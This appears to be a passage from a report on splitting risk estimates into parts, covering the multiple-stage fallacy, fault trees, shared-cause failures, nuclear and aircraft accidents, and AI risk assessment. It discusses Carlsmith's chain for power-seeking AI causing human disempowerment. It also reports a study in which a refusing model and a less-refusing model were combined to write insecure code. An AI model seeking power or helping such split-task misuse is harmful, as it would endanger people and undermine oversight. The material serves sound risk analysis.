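Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this the "multiple-stage fallacy" in a Facebook post. The main example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver named six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which makes 1.6% overall. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, Trump had passed four of the stages by late March 2016. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

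Things with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, and Arbital, an online reference site, accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance. It criticizes the estimates for the last two stages. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than Silver thought in August, so the chances at the fifth and sixth should be those of a strong candidate. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), a reply by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, quotes a version in which Yudkowsky puts this error "first and foremost".

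The error can be large. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of being strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance of being weak, with a 30% chance of passing each stage. The initial chance of passing any given stage is 36%, and multiplying that figure across six stages gives 0.2%. The correct answer is 5.4%, because nearly all candidates who pass six stages are strong. After four successes, the chance of passing the fifth stage is 84%. Arbital suggests that even people who know to make this adjustment may adjust too little, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one.

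Arbital makes two further criticisms of the method. First, some of the listed stages may be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth. Second, people prefer to assign middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. Yudkowsky calls this "a doomed methodology" and concludes that nobody should reason this way at all.

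That goes too far. The chain rule is a theorem, so if the steps are necessary and the conditional probabilities are right, the product is correct however many steps there are. The claim about middling probabilities is also doubtful as a general rule. In 1977, the psychologists who ran the car experiment asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and what the odds were that their answer was right. People gave odds of 50 to 1 or more for about half their answers. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. If six steps were each given odds of 100 to 1, their product would be 94%. If each step actually held 73% of the time, the true probability would be 15%.

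So a chain can also produce a total that is much too high. Which error is more likely depends on who is answering and what the question is about. After the GPT-4 test in which chains beat direct answers, niplav still thought chains push forecasts too close to zero.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known chain in the debate about AI risk. It estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI systems that humans have lost control of will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

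| Premise | Probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
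| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, but in May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to several premises can produce an increase of this size, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five would raise the total from 5% to 12%. Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations were fresh.

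Carlsmith had anticipated most of what critics say about such chains. He warns that readers may not adjust enough for the earlier premises being true, and that a reluctance to give high probabilities makes the total depend on the number of premises. He also accepts that the same outcome could come about in other ways. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or systems that do not meet the definition in the first premise might seek power anyway. The 5% is therefore a lower bound even for catastrophes of this kind, and Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for the missing routes. The estimate also excludes catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

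If Carlsmith is right about the size of that addition, the alternative routes are a fairly small problem. Errors in the conditional probabilities could matter more, since a modest error in the same direction at every step can double the total. But the size of the addition is a guess about "all other problems", and people in the car experiment got that kind of guess wrong.

Carlsmith defends the method partly by noting that the alternatives have faults too. Someone who forecasts the outcome directly, or from only two or three premises, can easily overlook how many things have to happen. Showing that one method is biased does not show that another is better, and some outcomes do need many conditions.

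The other defence is that explicit premises show people where they disagree, which was Carlsmith's main reason for giving numbers. A reader who now considers the first premise certain can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the total to 8%. If that reader still thinks the risk is 50%, the disagreement must lie in the later premises or in the routes that the chain leaves out. Researchers can also collect evidence on one premise at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) assesses claims close to Carlsmith's and includes a table matching them to his six premises. This defence is good, but it supports publishing the premises more than trusting their product. It also depends on everybody reading the premises the same way, and Carlsmith admits that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently.

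### Splitting the question twice

The form of the split can move the total in either direction, so an assessor should split the question in two different ways and compare the totals. Carlsmith's appendix includes alternative versions of his estimate. One reduces the six premises to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gives about 5%. Another lists the ways things could turn out well and gives about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Carlsmith deliberately made the numbers consistent, so their agreement does not confirm the estimate. For a real check, different people should answer each version, or the same people should record both sets of answers before comparing them.

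In the ransomware example, the chances of getting in, reaching the important files and finding no usable backup were 10%, 50% and 40%, giving a 2% chance of success. The assessor could instead ask a second group how 100 attempts usually end. Suppose they say that 85 never get in, 6 get in but do not reach the files, 4 reach the files of a firm with a backup, and 5 succeed. The chance of success would then be 5%, and the expected yearly damage would rise from $100 million to $250 million.

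The assessor can then work out where the difference comes from. The second group's answers imply probabilities of 15%, 60% and 56% for the three steps. Each is somewhat higher than the first group's figure, and the differences compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Records of past attacks might show which group is closer on the first step. If no evidence settles the matter, reporting a range from $100 million to $250 million is more honest than presenting the total from only one of the splits.

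Changing the units is an easier test, and it can reveal large inconsistencies. In 1980, Fischhoff and MacGregor asked people how many of every 100,000 people who catch influenza die of it, and the average answer was 393. They told another group that 80 million Americans catch influenza in a normal year and asked how many die. The average answer was 4,800, which is 6 in 100,000. The true figure was about 1 in 100,000. An assessor could ask one group for the percentage of ransomware attempts that succeed and another for the number of successes in 100,000 attempts.

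Two splits can still give the same wrong answer, for example if both leave out the same route. niplav suggests a structure that makes this less likely. The assessor divides the outcome into scenarios that do not overlap and together cover every possibility, then writes a separate chain of steps for each. For ransomware, the scenarios might be an attack that starts with a deceptive email, one that starts with a stolen password, and one that starts in any other way. The last scenario needs its own specialist, who should start by listing what "any other way" might include.

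## What happens when the pieces share a cause?

The simplest way to combine the answers to the sub-questions is to multiply the probabilities. This is correct only if the events are independent, meaning that learning how one turned out does not change the probability of another. Often they are not independent, because one cause affects several of them. Nuclear engineers have studied this problem longest, since a reactor's safety depends on backup equipment and a flood can ruin the backup along with the original. Their experience shows that the error can be large and is hard to correct.

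### How to calculate a fault tree

An engineer who draws a fault tree starts with the accident, called the top event, and works back through AND and OR gates to its causes. The tree stops at basic events, which are failures simple enough that engineers have data on them.

*Probabilistic Fault Tree Analysis* (Mohindra, 2002) uses the example of a scrubber, a machine that cools and cleans hot gas. It has a fan, a feedwater pump and a filter, none of which has a backup. It also has two quench pumps and two circulation pumps, and in each pair one pump can do the work of both. The top event is that the scrubber fails.

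The engineer next finds the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic events that cause the top event. The fan's failure is a minimal cut set by itself. The failure of both quench pumps is another, because the scrubber still works if either one fails but not if both do. The fan and filter failing together is not a minimal cut set, since the fan's failure is enough. The engineer multiplies the probabilities of the basic events in a cut set to get the probability of the set. Mohindra chose the figures for illustration.

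| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fan | | 9% |
| Feedwater pump | | 6% |
| Filter | | 3% |
| Both quench pumps | 8% × 7% | 0.56% |
| Both circulation pumps | 5% × 4% | 0.20% |

Adding the five probabilities gives 18.8%, which is slightly too high because it counts the overlaps twice. It is better to multiply the chances of avoiding each cut set (0.91 × 0.94 × 0.97 × 0.9944 × 0.998, or 0.823) and subtract the result from 1, which gives 17.7%. The difference hardly matters for rare accidents. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) say in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that the simple sum is generally within 10% of the right answer when the total is below 0.1.

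All of this assumes that the basic events are independent. In Mohindra's tree, the failure of one quench pump does not make the other more likely to fail. An engineer who knows of something that would stop both pumps, such as a power cut, has to add it to the tree as a separate basic event.

### Two pumps and a power cut

Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, and an accident happens only if both fail to start. Each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the pumps fail together once in a million demands.

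Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures are caused by a failure of their shared power supply. The power then fails once in 10,000 demands, and each pump fails through some fault of its own 9 times in 10,000. The tree's two minimal cut sets are a power failure, with a probability of 0.0001, and a separate fault in each pump, with a probability of 0.0009 × 0.0009, or 0.00000081. Together they come to about one in 10,000, a hundred times the first answer, although neither pump has become less reliable.

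An assessor who splits the work can easily miss this. If separate specialists study the two pumps, each will correctly report one failure in 1,000, including failures caused by power cuts. The assessor multiplies the two figures and gets one in a million. Because the totals don't show the overlap, the assessor also needs each specialist's list of causes, and somebody has to compare the lists.

Adding more pumps does not help much. With three independent pumps, the chance of losing all of them would be one in a billion, but with a shared power supply it stays at one in 10,000. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025), who works at NASA, explains that no amount of redundancy can bring the risk below the probability of the shared cause. He finds that a third or fourth identical unit usually adds little. Using different technologies and manufacturers, or putting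 the units in separate places, helps more.

Shared causes matter much less in a system with few backups. If a tenth of the pump failures in Mohindra's scrubber had a shared cause, the chance of failure would rise only from 17.7% to about 18.5%, because most of that chance comes from the fan, the feedwater pump and the filter. In a system where no single failure is enough to cause the whole system to fail, shared causes can make up nearly all the risk. Vesely and colleagues warn that for cut sets with two or more parts, the true values "may be quite higher" than the calculated ones.

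### The beta factor

A shared power supply is easy to draw. It is harder to list every maintenance mistake, manufacturing defect or piece of debris that could disable two pumps at once. In 1975 the engineer Karl Fleming proposed covering all such causes with a single number, the beta factor (β), which is the share of a component's failures that also disable its partners. If each of two components fails with probability p, then:

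P(both fail) ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

With p at 0.001 and β at 0.1, this gives the one in 10,000 from the pump example. The method assumes a shared cause disables every component in the group, which makes it too pessimistic for groups of more than three or four. For larger groups, engineers use models with separate numbers for two components failing together, three failing together, and so on.

Analysts estimate β from operating records. Suppose they show 90 occasions when one pump of a pair failed and 5 when both did. That makes 100 pump failures, of which 10 were shared, so β is 10%. But records usually list only failures, so the analyst also has to know how often a test could have revealed one. If plants tested the two pumps on different dates, they had twice as many chances to catch a shared fault, and the same records imply a β of only about 5%. In *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, Stott,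 Britton and colleagues note that the standard nuclear models make two distinct assumptions about testing, and they examine how this affects engineers who use the nuclear figures for spacecraft.

Jones gives one tenth as the typical share of failures with a common cause, but recent American figures for some equipment are much lower. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a database that Idaho National Laboratory keeps for the regulator. It reports that about 1.1% of failure-to-start events in groups of two motor-driven pumps disable both pumps. That is equivalent to a β of 1% to 2%, depending on how the pumps are tested. At that rate, the two pumps in the example would fail together about once in 46,000 to 85,000 demands, which is still 12 to 22 times as often as if their failures were independent.

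The figure also depends on the cause. When something in the pumps' surroundings causes the failure, such as heat or debris, 3.5% of failure events disable both. The figure also varies by type of equipment. Ma and colleagues put strainers well above the general average and pumps below it. The database has 164 common-cause events for 1997 to 2001 but only 13 for 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for the plants, but having less data makes the remaining risk harder to measure.

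People assessing AI-assisted attacks have no comparable database. Engineers working with new equipment have a similar problem, and the safety standard IEC 61508 lets them estimate β from a checklist of questions about design and operation. People assessing AI-assisted attacks could use the same formula, but a β of one tenth taken from data on pumps would be only a guess.

### A chain of attack steps

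Shared causes have the same effect on a chain of steps. Suppose a cyber attack has five steps, and the average attacker has a 30% chance of completing each one. Multiplying gives a 0.3^5, or 0.24%, chance of completing all five.

But attackers differ in skill. Suppose half of them have a 50% chance at every step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average at each step is still 30%. The skilled half complete all five steps 3.125% of the time (0.5^5), and the unskilled half almost never do (0.1^5, or 0.001%). The average chance of completing all five is therefore about 1.56%, more than six times the first answer. Skill is the shared cause here, as the power supply was for the pumps.

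Most attackers who reach the second step are skilled, and nearly all who reach the fourth are, so passing the earlier steps is evidence of skill. Arbital found that Silver's estimate for Trump wrongly ignored this kind of evidence.

| Step | Chance for the average attacker | Chance for attackers who get this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 43% |
| 3 | 30% | 48% |
| 4 | 30% | 49.7% |
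| 5 | 30% | 49.9% |

Multiplying the last column gives 1.56%, the right answer. So the assessor can remove the error without measuring skill, by asking at each step about attackers who have completed the earlier ones. Event trees encourage this kind of question because they set out sequences of events linked by conditional probabilities. *Fault Trees vs. Event Trees in Reliability Analysis* (1984) distinguishes them from fault trees on this point.

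Good answers are hard to get because a specialist in the fifth step may know how hard that step is, but not what kind of attacker completes the other four. It may be easier to describe two attackers, one skilled and one unskilled, and ask every specialist about both. The assessor then multiplies the five probabilities for each attacker and averages the two results, weighted by the estimated share of attackers who are skilled. This takes ten answers instead of five, plus the estimate of that share, but no specialist has to reason about anyone else's step.

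The same arithmetic applies when the attackers are all alike and the assessor is unsure how capable an AI system is. Suppose the assessor thinks the system is equally likely to give them a 50% chance of success at every step or a 10% chance at every step. The probability of a complete attack is again 1.56%. This case is probably more important for frontier AI. Jackson and colleagues expect a model's capabilities to be highly correlated across the steps of a scenario, because a model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection.

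### When dependence lowers the total

Dependence does not always make a risk larger. The direction depends on how the parts combine and on whether they tend to go together.

| How the parts combine | Parts tend to go together | One part makes the other less likely |
|---|---|---|
| All must happen (AND) | Total is higher | Total is lower |
| Any one is enough (OR) | Total is lower | Total is higher |
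| Average quantities multiplied | Total is higher | Total is lower |

A chain of steps can be less likely than the product of their separate probabilities if success at one step makes the next one harder. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of breaking into a network and, if no alarm goes off, a 30% chance of then stealing the files. If the break-in sets off an alarm that cuts the second chance to 10%, the attack succeeds 3% of the time, not 9%.

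With an OR gate, parts that tend to succeed on the same attempts give a lower total than independent parts would, because they overlap more. In the ransomware example, a deceptive email works on 7% of attempts and a stolen password on 5%. If these were independent, at least one would work on 11.65% of attempts. But both tend to work on the same careless firms, so the total is 10%.

For rare events, a mistake about dependence matters far more at an AND gate than at an OR gate. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands, the chance that at least one fails is between one and two in 1,000, whatever the dependence. But the chance that both fail could be anywhere from one in a million to one in 1,000 if they tend to fail together. An assessor with little time should therefore look for shared causes first among the safeguards that must all fail for the harm to occur.

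Dependence also matters for quantities other than probabilities. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. In the ransomware example, attackers make 500 attempts each on average. Suppose half of them make 800 attempts and succeed 3% of the time, while the others make 200 and succeed 1% of the time. The averages across attackers are still 500 and 2%, but the number of successes rises from 2,000 to 2,600, and the expected yearly damage rises from $100 million to $130 million. If the success rates are swapped, so that the attackers who try more often succeed less often, the expected damage falls to $70 million.

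### What happened to the Reactor Safety Study

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) is the best test of these methods on a large and consequential question. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, analysed two American reactors and estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The team considered both people and shared causes. Lambert, a fault tree analyst on the study, lists hardware, maintenance, testing and human error as separate contributions to a safety system being unavailable in *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis* (1975).

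When the analysts suspected a shared cause but had no data, they calculated the probability under full independence and under complete dependence, then took the geometric mean of the two results. For the two pumps, that is the square root of 0.000001 × 0.001, or about one in 32,000. Current American pump data imply a fairly close figure, but nobody in 1975 had evidence for choosing that point between the extremes.

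In March 1975, while the team was finishing its report, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire burned for about seven hours, damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency cooling systems of one reactor. Operators kept its core covered with water using pumps outside those systems. The emergency systems were meant to back each other up, but their cables ran through the same space. The team added a short analysis of the fire to its final report and estimated that such fires would raise the chance of a core melt by about a fifth. The analysts had given little thought to fire because it was missing from their analysis, much as people shown a car fault tree with branches removed gave little thought to the missing faults.

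The regulator later asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study greatly understated their uncertainty. It also criticized how the study treated shared causes. In January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had compared the danger from reactors to that from meteorites, and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable.

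The regulator kept the method, however. The Lewis group had recommended using fault trees and event trees more widely, and Vesely and colleagues cite that recommendation as a reason for publishing their handbook. The group also valued the study's finding that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a very large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. It complained that the regulator's priorities did not reflect this finding.

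About two months after the regulator's statement, a routine disturbance at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania turned into the worst accident in the history of American nuclear power. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and a relief valve opened and stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The study had not analysed this reactor design, but it had drawn attention to accidents of this kind.

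The later record suggests, but does not prove, that the estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years was too low. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years and have had major core melts at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the true rate were one in 20,000, the chance of three or more such accidents would be about 8%. Chernobyl's reactor, however, was very different from those in the study. The United States alone has had one accident in nearly 5,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one in that time would be about 22%, while at a rate twenty times as high, the chance of one or none would be about 4%. After half a century, the American record is still not enough to determine the rate to within a factor of ten.

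At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded the backup power for several reactors, and three cores melted within days. Counting them as three accidents instead of one raises the worldwide accident rate from about one in 7,000 reactor-years to one in 4,000. Analysts still have little data on this kind of dependence. Ma and colleagues explain that the American database records common-cause failures one reactor at a time, and that a limited study of failures across reactors on the same site is only now planned.

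For AI assessors, the study supports splitting a question more than it supports trusting the total. It drew attention to small faults that experts had neglected, which a single figure for the whole risk could not have done. Similarly, Vesely and colleagues consider the calculated values useful mainly for comparisons when every cut set in a tree has at least two parts. Even comparisons need some care, because ignoring shared causes makes the parts of a system with the most backups look safer than they are.

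### The cost of modelling dependence

As a model grows, an assessor who wants to include dependence between its parameters soon has too many questions to ask. A model with n parameters has n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs, and each pair could be correlated. Jackson and colleagues point out that 5 parameters have 10 pairs and 10 have 45. They report that most current AI risk models assume independence, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

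Assuming independence also makes a model's result look more certain than it is. If a simulation draws the parameters' values independently, their errors partly cancel, whether or not that happens in reality. Suppose a model multiplies ten parameters, each with a typical error of a factor of 2.5. The typical error in the product is a factor of about 18 if the errors are independent, but about 900 if each pair has a correlation of 0.5. An assessor who reports the first figure when the second is correct understates the uncertainty, which is the main fault the Lewis group found in the Reactor Safety Study.

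A Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which, can represent dependence directly, but the number of probabilities it needs can grow very quickly. A yes-or-no event with two yes-or-no influences needs 4 conditional probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues add that a standard network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. They also warn that modelling dependence can add parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose, which they see as a strong practical argument for models with few parameters.

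A model with ten parameters has 45 pairwise correlations to estimate, which is a good reason to keep a model small but a weaker reason to assume independence. Leaving the correlations out amounts to setting them all to zero, which is also a guess, and usually a worse one than a rough positive figure. It takes less work to name the one or two causes that most of the parameters share. If the main one is the AI system's capability, the assessor can ask for all ten parameters twice, once for a weaker system and once for a stronger one. This requires 20 answers and a probability for each level of capability, and no specialist has to estimate a correlation.

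If even that is too much work, the assessor can at least calculate the extremes. In the chain of five attack steps, the chance of completing all five is 0.24% if the steps are independent and 30% if every attacker either completes them all or fails them all.

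## Which dangers arise between the pieces?

Interaction risks come from how the parts act on each other. If the sub-questions leave out such a risk, the total will omit it even when every specialist answers correctly. An assessor can correct a misjudged dependence between two sub-questions with a better conditional probability, but that won't account for a risk that no sub-question covers.

Parts that work as intended sometimes combine in an unexpected way. Suppose a backup specialist correctly reports that a small firm has a working backup system, which replaces the old copy of each file every night with the newest version. If an attacker quietly locks the files and waits a day before demanding money, the system will replace the good copies with locked ones.

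In other cases, each specialist relies on something that another was supposed to check. A network specialist may accept weak internal defences because the firm can restore its files from a backup. The backup specialist may assume that those same defences keep attackers away from the backup server. Either assumption would be reasonable if somebody had checked it.

A danger can also arise when a change in one answer leads attackers or defenders to behave differently, which changes the other answers.

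### When attackers and defenders react

In the invented ransomware example, 200 attackers who succeeded on 2% of their attempts did $100 million of damage a year. If a better AI system raises the chance of success to 3%, an assessor who updates only that number gets $150 million. But the crime is now more profitable, and if that attracts another 100 attackers, the damage is $225 million. Firms may then improve their defences. If this pushes the chance of success back to 2% and the extra attackers give up, the damage returns to $100 million.

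The same improvement in AI could therefore more than double the yearly damage or leave it unchanged. Adding a correlation between the number of attackers and their success rate would capture part of this, but not how soon the firms respond or how much damage occurs before they do.

Most current AI risk models are snapshots of a likely attack against fixed defences, according to Jackson and colleagues. But attackers and defenders may respond to each other during a single attack that lasts for weeks, and their methods change from month to month. An assessor could calculate each month from the one before, so that this month's attacks affect next month's defences. With four numbers a month, a year would require 48, plus rules for how each side reacts. The assessor could instead keep the model simple and replace it often. That seems more realistic while there is so little data on reactions, although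 participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see, so small failures combine in surprising ways. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so quickly that failures spread before anyone has time to isolate them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since each adds new connections.

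The theory grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island. A light in the control room there depended on the electrical command to the relief valve, not on the valve's position. When the valve stuck open, the light still went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed.

Perrow's critics point to organisations that have run complex, tightly coupled systems for decades with few serious accidents. Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and credited their safety to constant training, overlapping checks and letting the most expert person make urgent decisions. Airlines have also become several times safer since 1984. The claim that an accident will happen eventually is very hard to test, however, because a good record cannot refute it. Perrow later said that several famous disasters, including Chernobyl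 and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, were not normal accidents, and blamed them on the people in charge.

Even if Perrow is right, his argument does not generally favour direct estimates, because an analyst who estimates the total in one judgement will not foresee a combination of failures that no designer could foresee. Estimates based on past accidents in similar systems are an exception, because the record includes accidents that nobody foresaw. The world's power reactors have a short record of this kind, but the most capable AI systems have none.

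### Leveson's argument that safety belongs to the system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system, so nobody can tell whether a plant is safe by examining one valve. A component that works exactly as specified can still cause an accident by acting at the wrong moment.

One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the legs jolted as they unfolded, the sensors registered this as contact with the ground, and the software shut off the engines about 40 metres up. Engineers knew the sensors could produce these false signals, but the software's written requirements did not mention them.

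The best reply to Leveson is that a fault tree already starts from the whole system. An analyst who begins with "the lander crashes" and asks what could stop the engines early can include a false landing signal, even though no part is broken, so this method could have revealed the danger. But the analyst has to ask how the parts might affect each other, and a specialist asked only how often the sensor fails will not supply the answer. Leveson's argument is therefore a strong objection to assessing each component alone, but a weaker objection to splitting an accident into its possible causes.

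### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the British reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air and exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air duct.

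The manufacturers had created this danger in stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979 and installed permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. A hot duct is safe if no fuel can reach it, and an overflow is much less dangerous if nothing hot is nearby.

The Nimrod had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) explains that the writers of a safety case divide a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence, much as a risk model splits a number. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Three organisations shared the work, and Haddon-Cave criticised all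 of them.

| Organisation | Its task | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Identify and assess the hazards | It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many |
| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team | Manage the work and deal with the remaining hazards | It did not read the reports carefully, and rated the hazard that destroyed the aircraft "Tolerable" |
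| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Give independent advice | It signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports |

BAE had recorded the fatal danger, the fire risk from the duct, as Hazard H73, but left it open and unclassified. It gave the other two organisations the impression that the assessment was complete, and they accepted this without checking. The safety case appeared to have passed through three organisations, but none of them had properly assessed H73.

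Dividing the work clearly contributed to this. Haddon-Cave wrote that the project team had "outsourced its thinking". In a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, he listed diluted responsibility among the main themes of the case and warned against parcelling up risk into neat packages. But the people involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They did not recognise the danger even after the duct on another Nimrod ruptured in November 2004, about four months before the safety case was finished.

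A single assessor who shared that assumption could easily have missed the danger too. The review found that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss, and three organisations could have prepared one if each had read what it received. Haddon-Cave recommended that the military bring safety cases in-house, but also complained that generalists had triumphed over specialists. This example therefore supports keeping someone responsible for the whole more than asking one person to do everything.

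Where engineers divide an aircraft also matters. If one specialist takes the fuel system and another takes the hot-air system, neither has to consider what happens where the two systems meet. Zonal hazard analysis divides the aircraft by location instead, so a fuel pipe and a hot duct in the same compartment belong to the same piece. The AAPWG, a British working group on ageing aircraft, notes that many aircraft entered service before this method became established. Later modifications may have invalidated the analyses that engineers had done.

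### Flooding, power and neighbouring reactors at Fukushima

When a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, three separate assumptions failed together. They were about how high the waves could be, how long a power cut could last and how much help one reactor could get from another.

The ground around reactors 1 to 4 at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was about 10 metres above the sea, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, officially expected a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008, a trial calculation for TEPCO gave a height of more than 15 metres, close to that of the tsunami that struck three years later. According to an extract from the International Atomic Energy Agency's later investigation report, published in the International Business Times, TEPCO took no interim measures in response to the higher estimates, and the regulator did not require it to act promptly.

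Japanese guidance on reactor design said engineers did not need to plan for a long loss of power, because somebody would repair the power lines or the emergency generators. In 2011, an earthquake cut the lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the tsunami flooded most of its generators. Two of the generators for reactors 1 to 4 stayed dry, but water had ruined the switchgear needed to carry their power. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) criticised the plant's probabilistic safety assessments for not considering flooding inside the buildings, even though a leaking pipe had flooded a generator there in 1991.

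The accident plans also allowed a reactor without power to draw it from the one next door. That makes sense if the fault affects only one reactor, but the flood cut off power to the neighbours as well. Sharing did work at reactors 5 and 6, where one surviving generator supplied both. Plans for the surrounding area had a similar gap. SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, a summary by a group that supports nuclear power, notes that the authorities had no coordinated arrangements for a nuclear emergency and a natural disaster at the same time.

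Dividing the question does not explain all of this. An investigation for Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The danger was therefore known five years before the accident, but nobody acted on it. World Nuclear News' *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano* reports that the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, blamed a widespread belief in Japan that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable". A single assessor would probably have shared that belief.

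Planning for each reactor separately better explains why preparation for an accident at several reactors was poor. Someone planning for one reactor can count on its neighbour for help and overlook that the same flood can reach both, which a planner for the whole site is more likely to notice. The IAEA now tells assessors to consider combinations of hazards and their effects on several reactors at once.

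### Testing AI systems one capability at a time

Tests of frontier AI systems often cover one capability or one type of hazard at a time. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tests leave out how capabilities interact with attackers' motives and with targets whose defences vary widely, as well as failures that spread from one AI agent to another. They say these omissions can make an estimate too high or too low. For example, a test that ignores defenders' reactions may exaggerate the damage.

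Most assessments also test a model in isolation rather than alongside other AI agents, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Many harms appear only after other companies build a model into their products, and there is no standard way to list what such a product depends on or who is responsible where its parts connect. Risks at those connections can therefore go unnoticed. The Nimrod case was similar, but here the companies involved may not even know about each other.

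Models that seem safe when tested separately can be dangerous together. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2025), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt paired a capable model that usually refused harmful requests with a weaker one that refused less often. When they tested each model alone on producing insecure code, neither succeeded more than 3% of the time. When they divided the task so that each model did the part it was suited to, the pair succeeded 43% of the time. Separate tests would have given accurate, reassuring results for each model and missed the danger of the pair. The models are now old, but the same problem can arise with other pairs in which one model is more capable and the other refuses less often.

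Once assessors know about a combination like this, they can add a question about it, in this case what an attacker could do with the new model and others already available. But they cannot test every combination. Ten capabilities make 120 groups of three, even before accounting for which tools the system can use or who is using it.

Risks can also build up over a series of releases. Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers assess marginal risk, meaning the extra risk compared with a baseline, which may be a competitor's model or the company's own previous one. Suppose every new model adds 10% to the risk from the one before, and assessors consider 10% acceptable. After eight releases, the risk has more than doubled, although no single assessment found a large increase. Better tests of each model would not solve this, because nobody assesses the total risk.

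### What an explicit structure reveals

Interaction risks are a serious problem for decomposed estimates, but direct estimates can miss them too. Readers can't tell from a single figure whether the analyst allowed for defenders' reactions. If the assessor publishes the four ransomware sub-questions, readers can see that none mentions those reactions.

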